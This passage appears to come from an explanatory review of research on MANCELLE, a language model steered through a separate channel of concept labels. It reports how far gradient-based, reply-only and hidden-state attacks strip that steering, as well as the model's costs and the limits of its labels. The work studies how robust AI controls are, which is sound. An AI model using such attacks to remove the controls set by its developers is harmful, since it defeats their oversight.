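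The fine-tuned Pythia with an instruction in its prompt is a stronger baseline. It lost a larger share of its steering than MANCELLE but still ended with a higher score, 1.41 against 1.23. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this baseline, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing, while MANCELLE's labels did not. Still, ordinary text and suitable fine-tuning gave strong and fairly durable control against this attacker.

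Stronger attackers reversed the ranking. The second attacker, like the first, had access only to the replies. It removed 2 of the 37 concepts successfully steered with fitted labels and 1 of the 33 steered with written descriptions, compared with 21 of 47 for the Pythia model with instructions and 11 of 33 for the Pythia model with labels. Two further attackers also had access to the gradients. MANCELLE kept 81% of its concept score against the less restricted one and just over 90% against the other, while the two Pythia baselines kept between 33% and 42%.

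All these attacks used the setting at which the chosen labels completely replace the predicted ones. This setting steered the model best, and at half strength the labels had little effect. But it also removes the only way a user's text can influence the labels, which is through the model's own predictions. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this influence if a developer lets the model predict its own labels, though they expect the attack to require access to the model's internals.

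### The channel or the labels

Unlike the other models, MANCELLE trained with detailed labels from the start, had a separate channel for its labels, and used spliced documents. No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the channel from that of the labels.

The Pythia baselines come closest, because one of them receives similar labels through the prompt. But that model was pretrained on different data and trained on the labels only during fine-tuning. Its weaker resistance could be due to the shared channel, the late introduction of the labels, or both. The splicing comparison leaves the labels and the channel in place, and resistance to attack was similar with and without splicing.

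A smaller version of MANCELLE, with 412 million weights, has better-matched baselines. Castillo and colleagues trained two ordinary models with the same data source and recipe. One had nearly as many weights (399 million), and the other had the same text layers but no encoder (286 million). Neither had labels or a channel in pretraining, so this comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences.

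After the attacks, the small MANCELLE with fitted labels scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, while no method on the larger control scored above 0.83. But no method on either control had scored above 0.91 before the attacks. The controls kept about as large a share of their starting scores as MANCELLE did. The matched comparison is therefore good evidence that the package makes steering stronger, but only weak evidence that it makes a given amount of steering harder to remove.

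A comparison is missing with a model pretrained on the same spliced documents, but with the same 844 labels written into the text as ordinary tokens. If that model resisted attacks as well as MANCELLE, the encoder would be unnecessary, and a developer could get the same benefit by labelling segments as Korbak and colleagues labelled sentences. The attention argument gives some reason to expect the separate channel to help in long conversations, but the attacks used only single questions.

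### What it costs

Labelling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget for the 3-billion-weight model. The share was this low only because the model trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, reusing the labels each time. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train without repeating any would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

MANCELLE also had slightly lower general ability. On a combined score where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1, it got 0.317, while the fine-tuned Pythia without steering data got 0.338. The repeated data, which Castillo and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger between the smaller models, where the controls had also repeated their data. The smaller MANCELLE scored 0.154 and its two controls scored 0.221 and 0.213. The training settings weren't identical, but the labels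 or the extra machinery may also reduce general ability.

The separation protects against text but not against changes inside the model. When the researchers altered the hidden states directly, MANCELLE's steering was about as vulnerable as that of the other methods. Among changes that left the replies reasonably fluent, the most damaging removed between 10% and 65% of the concept score, depending on the method, and 39% for fitted labels in MANCELLE. A gradient-based attacker that could also change certain vectors inside 14 of the layers removed most of the steering. A company that runs the model on its own computers can prevent such changes, unless it publishes the weights.

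### Labels outside the training data

Even if a model follows a label reliably, its training may not have covered that label in the current context. Castillo and colleagues prove that their training loss is lowest when the model's predictions are correct for every pairing of context and labels that occurs in the training data. Predictions for other pairings don't affect the loss, so the model's behaviour there depends on how it happens to generalise.

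Most settings of the labels fall into this category. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 labels out of 844, but the training corpus had only about 420 million boundaries between segments. Splicing adds unusual pairings of labels with *earlier* text, such as labels for tax law after text about volcanoes, but it doesn't add unusual combinations of labels, because each set still describes a passage someone wrote.

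In these tests, MANCELLE generalised to some extent. The test concepts never appeared in its training, and the developers set the labels from examples or a description instead of computing them from the reply. But its tuning data included 361,000 conversations in which the answer brought in an unrelated concept, so it had already been trained on this general kind of task. Each test also used only one concept. Combining two or more may be harder, as it was for the steering tokens trained in frozen models.

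The problem is clearest when labels contradict each other. Suppose a developer labels a million responses, marking 1% as polite and 1% as blunt. If the labels were independent, about 100 responses would have both, but polite responses are rarely blunt, so there might be none. A model asked for both could write something polite, something blunt, or an odd mixture, and nothing in its training would make one of these more correct than the others.

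Extreme values raise the same difficulty. If a developer rates responses from 0 to 4 and almost none get a 4, the model has little information about what a 4 looks like, and nothing in the training data gives meaning to a request for 5. MANCELLE avoids part of this problem because each of its labels is either present, absent or not mentioned. Its strength setting controls how far the chosen labels replace the predicted ones, up to complete replacement. As a result, a developer can't ask for slightly more of a quality than the labels imply.

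Castillo and colleagues tried two ways of steering MANCELLE away from concepts. Reversing the labels, by marking those that fit the concept as absent, worked well. But writing a description of what to avoid steered the model towards the concept. The program that converts sentences into labels apparently picks up the topic of a sentence and misses the negation, so a developer who typed "no violence" might get more violence.

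A label must also exist before anyone can set it. The 844 labels were meant to be broad enough that developers wouldn't have to decide in advance what to control. But they come from a corpus of educational web pages, and the researchers dropped every feature active in fewer than one segment in 100,000. A kind of harm rarer than that in the corpus may have no label of its own, in which case a developer can only approximate it with labels for more common things.
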